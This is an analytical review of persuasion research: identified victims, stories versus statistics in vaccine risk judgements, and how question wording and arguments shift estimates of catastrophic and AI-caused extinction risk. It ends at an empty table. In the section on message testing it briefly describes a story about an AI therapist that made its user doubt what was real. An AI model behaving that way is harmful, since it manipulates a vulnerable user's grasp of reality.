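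Another well-known experiment has also failed to replicate. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people were more willing to help pay for medical treatment when they learned about one identified sick child than when they learned about a group of eight or a child without a name or picture. Their study had 120 participants. When a later team repeated it with 1,835 Americans, who said how much of an imagined $5 they would donate, neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a difference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in donations, volunteering or support for policies. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, examines whether people give less help as the number of victims grows. There is still some evidence that they do, but it doesn't show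 whether a name or a photograph makes people more generous.

In experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and personal details of victims strengthened people's emotions but generally did not make them more willing to donate. One experiment compared a description of a hospital's work with a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer. The letter produced more emotion, but people who read it were less willing to donate. A fundraiser who judges appeals by how much they move people could easily choose the less effective one, much as Collins and colleagues had warned about vivid messages.

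If the effect exists, it is not clear that people should try to overcome it. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the inconsistency alone does not show whether people give too much to individuals or too little to everyone else. A charity that uses Rokia's photograph to raise money for a whole region might do more good than one that publishes only the statistics, but only if the photograph raises more money, and the newer experiments give little reason to expect that.

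### How often the weaker form of message wins

The small effects of stories and vividness are typical of research on persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken combined 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants, on choices that message writers face, such as whether to use humour, metaphors or rhetorical questions, and whether to describe gains or losses. The median effect was r = 0.10. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the better version would have about a 56% chance of being more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who saw the worse one.

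They also calculated how much the effect of each choice varies from one use to another. A confidence interval gives the likely range for the average effect, but someone writing a single message needs the likely range for that message's effect, which is called a prediction interval. For 28 of the 30 choices, the 95% prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that is better on average can be worse in a particular message. The table gives the results for the choices that matter here, along with the amount of evidence for each. The last column is a rough calculation from the intervals, assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution.

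| Choice | Average advantage (r) | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the other version does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid instead of dull | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 | 17% |
| Narrative instead of non-narrative | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 | 22% |
| Identifiable victim instead of an unidentified one | 0.052 | −0.174 to 0.273 | 32% |
| Statistics instead of a story | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 | 40% |
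| More evidence instead of less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | About 1% |

A writer who always chose statistics over stories would therefore pick the less persuasive option about two times in five, compared with about three in five for a writer who always chose stories. Giving more evidence is a much safer choice than either. These figures are not corrected for selective publication, which O'Keefe and Hoeken warn may have inflated the averages.

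Knowing the audience or the type of message helps only a little in predicting whether a story will be more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at results for particular audiences and types of message. In print, narratives had a small average advantage (r = 0.055), but the prediction interval extended down to −0.127, so a narrative could still be less persuasive in a new study. Even when they picked the most favourable single condition for each message design choice, the median increase in the average effect was only 0.06. They finished searching for meta-analyses in November 2019, before Freling and colleagues published their results on severe threats. Severity might prove more useful than the conditions O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, but the results so far are discouraging.

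Even a small average effect could lead to many more vaccinations if the better message costs nothing extra and reaches millions of people. The effects here are differences between two messages, so a value near zero may mean that both work well.

The same figures help explain why experiments on stories and vividness so often contradict one another. Detecting an effect of r = 0.10 with 80% reliability takes about 780 participants, but the median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161, which gives it only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect that small. Most experiments also use a single example of each kind of message, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to studying the differences between men and women by observing one man and one woman. Such an experiment can show that a letter about Rokia raised more money than a particular list of food shortages, but the result may not hold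 for other stories and statistics.

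## Do stories change estimated probabilities or only the sense of danger?

When people have just read a statistic about a risk, stories of harm greatly affect how dangerous it seems to them but only slightly affect their estimate of its probability. The effect on their estimates may grow over time, because people forget statistics faster than stories.

### The first experiments

In a 1977 experiment, Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett found that a few short personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average course ratings did. In 2001, Peter Ubel and colleagues found that people who read a disproportionate number of negative patient testimonials about heart surgery were less likely to choose bypass surgery than people who read a balanced set. In a second study, people who read no testimonials were the most likely to choose it (58%). These experiments measured choices,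 so a testimonial could have put someone off surgery either by making failure seem more likely or by making it seem worse.

In *The influence of narrative v. statistical information on perceiving vaccination risks* (2011), Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues began to separate these possibilities using stories from a simulated online forum. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, the stories lowered the perceived chance of an adverse event but made such events seem more severe. Highly emotional stories affected perceived risk more, while richer detail made no difference.

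Other researchers used the word "risk" for likelihood alone. In 2008 John de Wit and colleagues compared statistics with a personal testimonial in a paper on "risk perception". Betsch and colleagues point out that the paper measured this by asking people to judge how likely the event was. Its results may seem to contradict those of a study that asked how dangerous a vaccine seemed, but only because the two studies asked different questions.

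### An invented vaccine

In the 2015 experiment by Betsch and colleagues, German students answered both kinds of question about a vaccine against "dysomeria", a fictitious severe disease. Half were told that the probability of an adverse event was 5%, and half that it was 40%, with a grid of 100 coloured symbols showing the same figure. They then read 20 short reports from an imaginary internet forum, including one from a member who had spent a week in bed with fever and another from a member who had gone straight from the injection to the gym. Either one or eight of the 20 reports described an adverse event, so the reports also implied a rate of 5% or 40%, which could match the statistic or conflict with it.

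Afterwards, the students gave the probability as a percentage, rated it on a seven-point scale from "almost zero" to "almost certain", and marked their perceived risk. Some answered the probability questions first, and others began with perceived risk. The table shows how strongly the statistic and the stories influenced each answer.

| Answer | Position | Weight of the statistic | Weight of the stories |
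|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage estimate | First | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| | After perceived risk | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Seven-point likelihood rating | First | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| | After perceived risk | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Perceived risk | First | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | After both likelihood questions | 0.51 | 0.16 |

These weights are standardised, so the influence of the statistic and of the stories is on a common scale. Because each had only two levels, doubling a weight gives the approximate gap between the two groups in standard deviations. Among students who answered the question first, reading eight bad reports instead of one raised perceived risk by about 0.86 standard deviations but the percentage estimate by only about 0.30.

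The seven extra bad reports had a small but statistically significant effect on the students' percentage estimates, a little under a fifth of the effect of raising the stated rate from 5% to 40%. If the estimates rose by the full 35 points when the stated rate did, the extra reports added six or seven points.

It is less certain that the stories influenced perceived risk more than the statistic did. Each combination of statistic, stories and first question had only 22 to 27 students, and a gap between weights of 0.43 and 0.29 could easily arise by chance in groups that small. But among students whose stories conflicted with the statistic, percentage estimates clearly followed the statistic while perceived risk leaned slightly towards the stories, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

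Perceived risk also predicted the students' intentions best. Its correlation with the intention to get vaccinated was −0.43, compared with −0.22 for the percentage estimate, and taking the other two answers into account as well did not improve the prediction. However, the three measures predicted intentions about equally well when each was tested only among the students who had answered it first, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.33. In a second experiment, perceived risk again predicted intentions (−0.41) and percentage estimates did not (0.01), but everyone had read the same rate of 20%, which gave them less reason to differ in their estimates.

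### Did the students believe their percentages?

Betsch and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a percentage may have prompted students to remember the "5%" they had read a few minutes earlier instead of consulting their own sense of how likely the event was. About 96% of these students could still recall the figure at the end, so their answers may not reflect what they had come to believe.

Ratings on the seven-point scale partly answer this objection, because the students couldn't copy a percentage onto it and the statistic still affected their ratings much more than the stories did. But the scale is too coarse to be conclusive, since students placed even 5% and 40% close together on it. The stories had a clearer effect on this rating when students had first thought about how risky the vaccination was. The stories therefore seem to have influenced beliefs about likelihood somewhat, in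 a way that the students' percentage estimates did not fully reflect.

Students who considered the adverse events more severe rated the vaccination as riskier, but gave much the same percentages as other students. The stories' effect on perceived risk doesn't seem to come from making the events seem worse, because adjusting for severity did not reduce it. Adjusting for the percentages as well did not remove it. Severity was measured imperfectly, with a single rating, so the adjustment could have missed some of its influence. Betsch and colleagues think that readers pick up a rough sense of how often harm occurs from the stories, and that this sense affects perceived risk more than it affects a stated percentage, though they admit that they can't fully explain why.

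### Alarming and reassuring stories

Stories raised perceived risk more than they lowered it. The correlation between the number of bad reports and perceived risk was 0.66 when the stated rate was 5%, but only 0.29 when it was 40%. Eight bad reports alarmed students who had read a low rate, while 19 reports of trouble-free vaccinations did much less to reassure students who had read a high one. The percentages showed no such asymmetry, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25.

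Betsch and colleagues call this asymmetry a negativity bias and suggest that ignoring a danger can do more harm than missing a benefit. But the evidence for the asymmetry was weak, because the effect of the stories did not vary significantly with the stated rate (p = 0.14).

Later work suggests that stories can reassure people too. Haase, Schmid and Betsch (2020), in *Impact of disease risk on the narrative bias in vaccination risk perceptions*, report three online experiments with 564 people, who all read that the rate of adverse events was 20%. They perceived more risk when 35% of the stories reported harm than when 20% did, and less when 5% did. Intentions to get vaccinated changed accordingly. The effect of the stories did not depend on how likely or severe the disease was, or on how susceptible people felt to it. Because a rate of 20% leaves room for movement in both directions, this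 is a fairer test of reassurance than the earlier comparison between 5% and 40%.

### Asking for the probability first

Question order changed how much the statistic and the stories affected perceived risk. When students had already judged the probability of an adverse event, the weight of the statistic rose from 0.29 to 0.51 and the weight of the stories fell from 0.43 to 0.16. Thinking about likelihood seems to have made them base their sense of danger more on the stated rate. A survey that asks for a percentage first may therefore underestimate how much the same stories would alarm people who never estimate one.

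The order of the questions had similar effects in the second experiment. Asking for a percentage first reduced the weight of the stories on perceived risk from 0.38 to 0.20. Asking about perceived risk first raised their weight on the percentage estimates from a statistically non-significant 0.10 to a significant 0.26. People may therefore give a different percentage if they first consider how dangerous a vaccine feels.

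Working with figures does not always have this effect. *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* reports two trials about dysomeria, with 430 and 541 people. Both used tables of benefits and harms, without stories. In the second trial, some people took a ten-question test on the table before rating the risk of the vaccination, but this did not make their ratings depend more on the rate of adverse events. Most of the questions covered other parts of the table or asked for calculations, so a direct question about the probability of harm may be more effective.

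In both trials, roughly doubling the rates of fever, headache and rash accounted for only about 1% of the variation in perceived risk. The vaccine's effectiveness accounted for about 8% in the first trial and 5% in the second, and people considered a more effective vaccine less risky. They may have counted the danger of catching the disease despite being vaccinated as part of the risk of vaccination. They may also have let a good impression of the vaccine influence their view of its side effects.

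### More stories, a different order and a choice to read them

In their second experiment, Betsch and colleagues recruited 464 people online. The stated rate of harm was always 20%, and people read either ten or 20 stories, of which 10%, 20% or 40% reported harm. Perceived risk increased with the proportion of bad stories but did not depend on the total number, so eight bad reports out of 20 were no more alarming than four out of ten.

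People spent about 11 seconds on each story in both sets, so they had not skimmed the longer one. They seem to have noticed the proportion and largely ignored that 20 cases are better evidence than 10.

The result is weaker evidence against a theory that Natalie Obrecht and colleagues proposed in 2009, that people give every piece of information equal weight, so a statistic about thousands of patients counts as just one more case. If a rate of 20% counts as one more report of no harm, 4 bad reports out of 10 become 4 out of 11 (36%), and 8 out of 20 become 8 out of 21 (38%). An experiment with a few dozen people in each group could not detect the difference between 36% and 38%.

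The stories also had as much effect when people read them before the statistic as after it, so their influence did not depend on being read last. Betsch and colleagues also considered whether people used the stories only because they assumed that a researcher would not show them anything irrelevant. To test this, they let 55 people choose whether to read the forum, and 43 did. The stories influenced these readers about as much as they influenced people who had to read them. The researchers admit that this does not rule out the explanation, because they were still offering the stories. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate reduction in the effect.

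People who were good with numbers were sometimes less affected by stories, but not consistently. In the first experiment, the stories did not affect the percentages given by students who rated themselves as good with numbers, but they affected those students' perceived risk as much as anyone's. In the second, which tested people's ability with seven mathematical problems, the stories had less effect on perceived risk among those who scored well. *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013) found instead that people who were good with numbers responded more to information in either format. The two 2015 results had p-values of 0.02 and 0.05 and were among many interactions the researchers tested, so they could be chance findings.

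### A day later

In the vaccine experiments, people answered within minutes of reading the statistic. Patients often decide days or weeks later, when they may have forgotten the statistic. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) measured how the influence of stories and statistics changed over a day.

Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Before they received any information, the best estimate was 50%. Each person saw three products and received a statistic about one, a story about another and nothing about the third. A statistic might state that four of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. A story described a single review, such as one by Justin, whose sushi fell apart and whose waiter was rude. People gave one estimate immediately and another the next day, and they knew that accurate answers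 could earn them a bonus both times. The final sample of 985 people excluded anyone who admitted writing the information down.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in the estimate | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Change remaining after a day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Correctly recalled the kind of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more influence than the story at first, but less than half as much a day later. In the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the effect of a statistic faded by 73% and the effect of a story by 32%.

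The stories clearly changed people's numerical estimates here, unlike in the vaccine experiments, where they had little effect on percentages. People given a story had no statistic about the same product, and a single review is useful evidence to someone who knows nothing else. For both stories and statistics, the immediate changes were close to what a correct calculation from the number of positive and negative reviews would give, and the imbalance between the two appeared only as people forgot.

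Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. Someone who has read about several products may not remember which of them had four good reviews out of 13, but will probably connect the broken sushi only with the restaurant. In support of this explanation, the advantage of stories grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. The effect of stories also faded faster when they resembled one another. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they read a statistic did not change its immediate effect, but it made the effect last longer.

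Stories did not need to arouse strong feelings to be remembered better than statistics. People recalled neutral stories correctly 49% of the time, compared with 61% for consistently positive or negative stories and 27% for statistics. Among people who recalled the information correctly, the effects of stories and statistics lasted about equally well. Most of the overall difference in how long the effects lasted therefore came from people who had forgotten the statistic or could not remember whether it was favourable.

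If a stated rate of adverse events fades from memory in the same way, a patient's percentage estimate should depend more on the stories a week after reading a leaflet than on the same day. This prediction is reasonable, but these experiments do not test it, because nobody in the main experiment saw both a story and a statistic about the same product. The interference account also suggests the shift would be smaller for vaccines, since a patient who reads about one vaccine has only one rate to remember, while 20 similar forum posts could easily be confused with one another.

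### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

A story can also change a numerical estimate when people know it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts' evaluations of an invented company were positive, again starting from 50%. People saw one analyst's recommendation, alone or with a short supporting story. In half the cases, they then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so their estimate should have returned to 50%.

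The estimates stayed about 1 point away from 50% on average after a recommendation alone, and 4.2 points away after a recommendation with a story. Stories still had more effect when people knew before reading them that they were irrelevant, so forgetting can't explain the result. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

Neutral stories did not have this lasting effect, although those about products were still easier to remember than statistics. The two findings probably have different causes. Distinctive details can help people remember a story, while a favourable or unfavourable account can make them imagine a good or bad company and give them a lasting impression of it. Musolff and colleagues found some evidence of this in voice recordings. When people described a company after learning that the information about it was irrelevant,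 a favourable or unfavourable story still shifted the emotional tone of their voices in the same direction, about twice as strongly as a recommendation alone did.

A four-point error matters little when the right answer is 50%, but it would nearly double an estimate of 5%. The right answer for every irrelevant recommendation in the experiment was 50%, so the experiment does not show whether an irrelevant story would change an estimate of a rare harm by as much.

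## How do people judge catastrophes that have never happened?

When people estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, the form of the question can change their answers far more than a story or an argument does. A person judging a vaccine can use the rate of adverse events in a trial, but there is no such rate for human extinction, and people who estimate its probability may never find out whether they were close. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly.

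### 5% or 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute also asked 912 college graduates from the general public some of the same questions. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results.

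| Who answered, and how | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds, after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The last two rows come from the same group of people. They first answered in percentages, and their estimates were much like those of the specialists and superforecasters. The researchers then went back to them with a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Counting only the 8 billion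 or so people alive today, the first estimate means an average of 400 million deaths and the second about 530.

A 5% chance is the same as 1 in 20, so people who meant 5% and respected description invariance would have written 20. But the researchers changed both the answer format and the list of examples, and either change could have lowered the answers. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because smaller percentages are awkward to express, whereas very small odds are easy to write. The examples show people how small a probability can be, but they may also suggest which numbers the researchers expect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to ask for percentages and for odds, each with and without the examples.

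When the institute tested a list without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger says this could mean that they are very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they only wanted to say the risk was very low. In the second case, their answer is closer to the words "very unlikely" than to an estimate, and multiplying it by a population makes little sense.

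The same problem can affect high numbers. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Other people would find 1% alarming. Two people's estimates can therefore differ much more than their levels of worry.

Nobody can check which of the public's two answers is closer to the truth, but researchers can test the method on rare events with known rates. Karger tried this informally with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was less than one in a million. After hearing the chance of being killed by lightning, she changed it to about 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate and made it more accurate.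 However, lightning is a useful comparison for stings because both kill a few people every year, and it is much less useful for judging the chance of human extinction.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the odds and examples on specialists or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for people with settled views or more practice with probabilities. But even a change a thousand times weaker than the public's would divide their estimates by 750.

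Smaller changes to the format affect people's answers too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button showing a range. The buttons produced substantially lower answers than typing or the slider, perhaps because two of them, for under 1% and for 1–5%, made low probabilities seem like acceptable answers. The average estimate overall was 24% and the median was 11%, so the public seems more than twice as fearful if the average is reported instead of the median.

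### When the wording describes slightly different events

Wording affects experts' judgements too. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about full automation in two ways. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

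These dates are of no use as current forecasts, but the 69-year gap between them is good evidence that wording affects answers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Both questions were also about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. The date for occupations may be later because the researchers asked about them had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles that people asked about tasks overlooked.

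The same survey found a smaller discrepancy on extinction. The median answer was 5% for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the pattern resembles the one for floods and earthquakes, where naming a cause raised the estimate.

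Changing the period and outcome a question asks about can make a large disagreement almost disappear. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones because the two questions cover different events. But a newspaper could use figures from the same 22 people to report either that the groups disagree sharply or that they broadly agree.

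### Disaster films

Films can show people in detail an event that no one has experienced. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change brings on a new ice age within days. In a study published in 2006, Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers before and after they saw it. The film made viewers more concerned about climate change, and many said they wanted to act. Yet they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than before. The viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction, so they may have dismissed some real possibilities along with the invented ones.

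Unlike the British study, a United States survey by Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film thought several effects of climate change more likely than people who had not. They were also more worried. But people who chose to see the film may already have held different views from those who didn't. The British study is better evidence of change because it followed the same people, although it covered only the short term and only people who had gone to see the film.

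About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, in November 1983. William Adams and colleagues ran national surveys just before and after the broadcast and found little change in opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists the film among those that raised the importance of an issue and mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. Both claims can be true, because a film can make people think about nuclear war more often, and want to prevent it, without changing their views on defence policy.

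Surveys around a national broadcast also lack a comparison group that the broadcast didn't affect. People discussed the film so widely that those who missed it still heard about it, and any change could have come from the discussion or from other news that week. Nuclear war also had some precedent for the audience. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered cities destroyed by ordinary bombing in the Second World War.

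### Stories and headlines that raise concern about AI

Unlike the film studies, experiments on AI risk can assign people to stories at random. Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. For each risk, one version described a single victim and the other gave statistics on the problem's scale. People rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

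*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the researchers' summary, reports that every kind of story raised concern, and that stories about an individual raised it slightly more. The difference was statistically significant, but in a sample this large, a p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a d of only about 0.11. This is close to the small average effect of identifying a victim in research on charity.

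People also rated the individual stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern. (A caption in the summary gives the opposite result for vividness, but the regression figures match the main text.) However, the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so people may have rated a story as more vivid because they were already more alarmed by it.

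The increase after both kinds of story is harder to interpret than the difference between them. Without a group that read something unrelated, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the stories rather than from answering the same questions twice. The summary is addressed to people who want to raise concern about AI, although it states that it makes no judgement about whether more concern is good. The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one set in the future and not based on a news report, so the lack of a real case did not prevent it from working. But it had one identifiable victim, which is different from asking people to imagine everyone's death.

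Headlines about catastrophe can raise concern too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias. People were still much more worried about the present harms. Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from these harms, not how to alarm the public. Their experiments are by far the largest on stories about AI and provide the best evidence that a short message about an AI catastrophe can make people more concerned about one.

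Making a threat seem close in time may do little by itself to alarm people, even though vividness is usually defined to include closeness. In a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague, described in a UC Merced news report, people read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The readers may also have disbelieved the dates, which came from unnamed experts.

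Much larger effects appear when researchers ask people to report their own change of mind. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. *Effective AI Outreach* advocates more outreach of this kind and presents the result as evidence that it works. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess the hoped-for answer, and "more concerned" could mean almost any amount. A better test would ask people how concerned they are now, and compare those who had read the warning with others who hadn't.

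### Arguments and estimated probabilities

There is no correct level of concern, so people can become more concerned about a catastrophe without changing their estimate of how likely it is. The studies that ask people for a probability mostly find that their estimates change only slightly.

In the main round of its poll, AI Impacts showed each of 500 people one of 11 arguments and asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after they read it. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Sixty-five per cent gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. If those percentages apply to all 500, a split between raised and lowered estimates at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

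One of the arguments was a control, which was presented as explaining how AI might threaten humanity but discussed only AI's contribution to producing music. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling. Some of the movement in the poll must therefore have been noise. The response format also affected this, since people who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

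In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, the least persuasive argument was, unexpectedly, that experts are worried. It included the example of a 5% chance of extinction, and a reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards that number. The average estimate at the start was 24%, so many people would have been right to lower theirs if they trusted the experts. An argument meant to alarm people can reassure them if it contains a number lower than their own estimate.

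AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says nobody checked the analysis carefully. It had written the arguments itself and was curious whether the ones it found weak would also fail with the public. The group published the embarrassing result for the music argument, which suggests that it was not trying to make its arguments look good.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a larger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, which was followed by 35 minutes of conversation and questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower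 one and 54 chose the same one.

The increase was largest among newcomers. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and the hour of discussion could have changed people's sense of how much they had known.

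These results do not show how the general public would react. The audience had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and already put the risk at about even odds. There was no control group, and people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in the second survey. Those who filled it in may have felt some pressure to agree, although the poll was anonymous. Nate Soares also had a stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, his co-author on the paper, led the conversation and raised counterarguments.

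The form of the question matters here too. People chose one of seven ranges, and moving from the middle range, 40–60%, to the next one up counted as an increase of 20 points. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. The survey also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which is different from asking them what will happen.

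Longer debate between informed people has not reliably changed their estimates either. In the tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The specialists' median estimate for extinction caused by AI did fall from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, warns against reading much into this, because other news could have influenced the specialists during those months. Many specialists also dropped out, which makes changes in the median hard to interpret. The 22 people in the later project each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments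 well, but their views hardly moved closer together.

A vivid scenario had little effect on AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field randomly assigned 111 of them to one of four readings, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. He found no significant change after any of the readings in how far the experts agreed with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

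The survey was too small to give a conclusive answer. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.85 or more. Other research has found much smaller effects from vivid messages. The comments are more informative than the averages. When asked what was implausible about the reading, one expert replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A vivid scenario may make the person telling it less credible to a reader who expects evidence. Field did the work on a fellowship in AI safety and hoped to find out which arguments persuade sceptics, so a null result was not the most useful result for him.

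### What people would act on

Messages about extinction did worst overall in a test of which messages about AI would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and the least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction also ranked above extinction.

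This is consistent with the finding that headlines about catastrophe raise concern. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about catastrophe with people who had read something else. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages on six themes, so one theme had to finish last even if all six were effective. A person could find the message about extinction convincing and still pick the one about jobs, because they can imagine losing their job next year. The test did not measure how likely people thought extinction was, or whether they went on to sign a petition or contact a politician.

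Each theme had three messages, so a single bad one could change the ranking. One message, a very short story about an AI therapist that had made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. That story's failure shows that a personal story does not always beat a plain statement. The low score for extinction may also be partly due to the particular three messages chosen for it.

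Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers with no link to their own lives. Their test did not vary any of these, so it can't show which is right. They also argue that long scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes rapidly accelerating AI, feel unrealistic because readers underestimate exponential growth, but they tested only short messages. The paper openly aims to mobilise the public in support of AI regulation, and two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. That gives them a reason to prefer whichever theme recruits the most people, even if the recruits' beliefs about the risk are inaccurate, and little incentive to check those beliefs.

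### Writing yourself into the scenario

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a longer story, with two experiments in which some people helped to write one about themselves. They used a system that asks for details of a person's life, drafts the start of a scenario around them and suggests continuations as they write. In one experiment, 894 Americans were each given one of three tasks. Some spent about seven minutes writing about how a cyberattack on satellites would disrupt their own day. Others read an account of such an attack that experts had prepared for a NATO workshop, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The other experiment, with 1,007 people, used the same three tasks for cuts to science funding, which in the story meant a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist.

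The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it, which estimates the effect of the experts' story compared with unrelated writing.

| Subject and outcome | Own story compared with experts' story | Own story compared with unrelated writing | Experts' story compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
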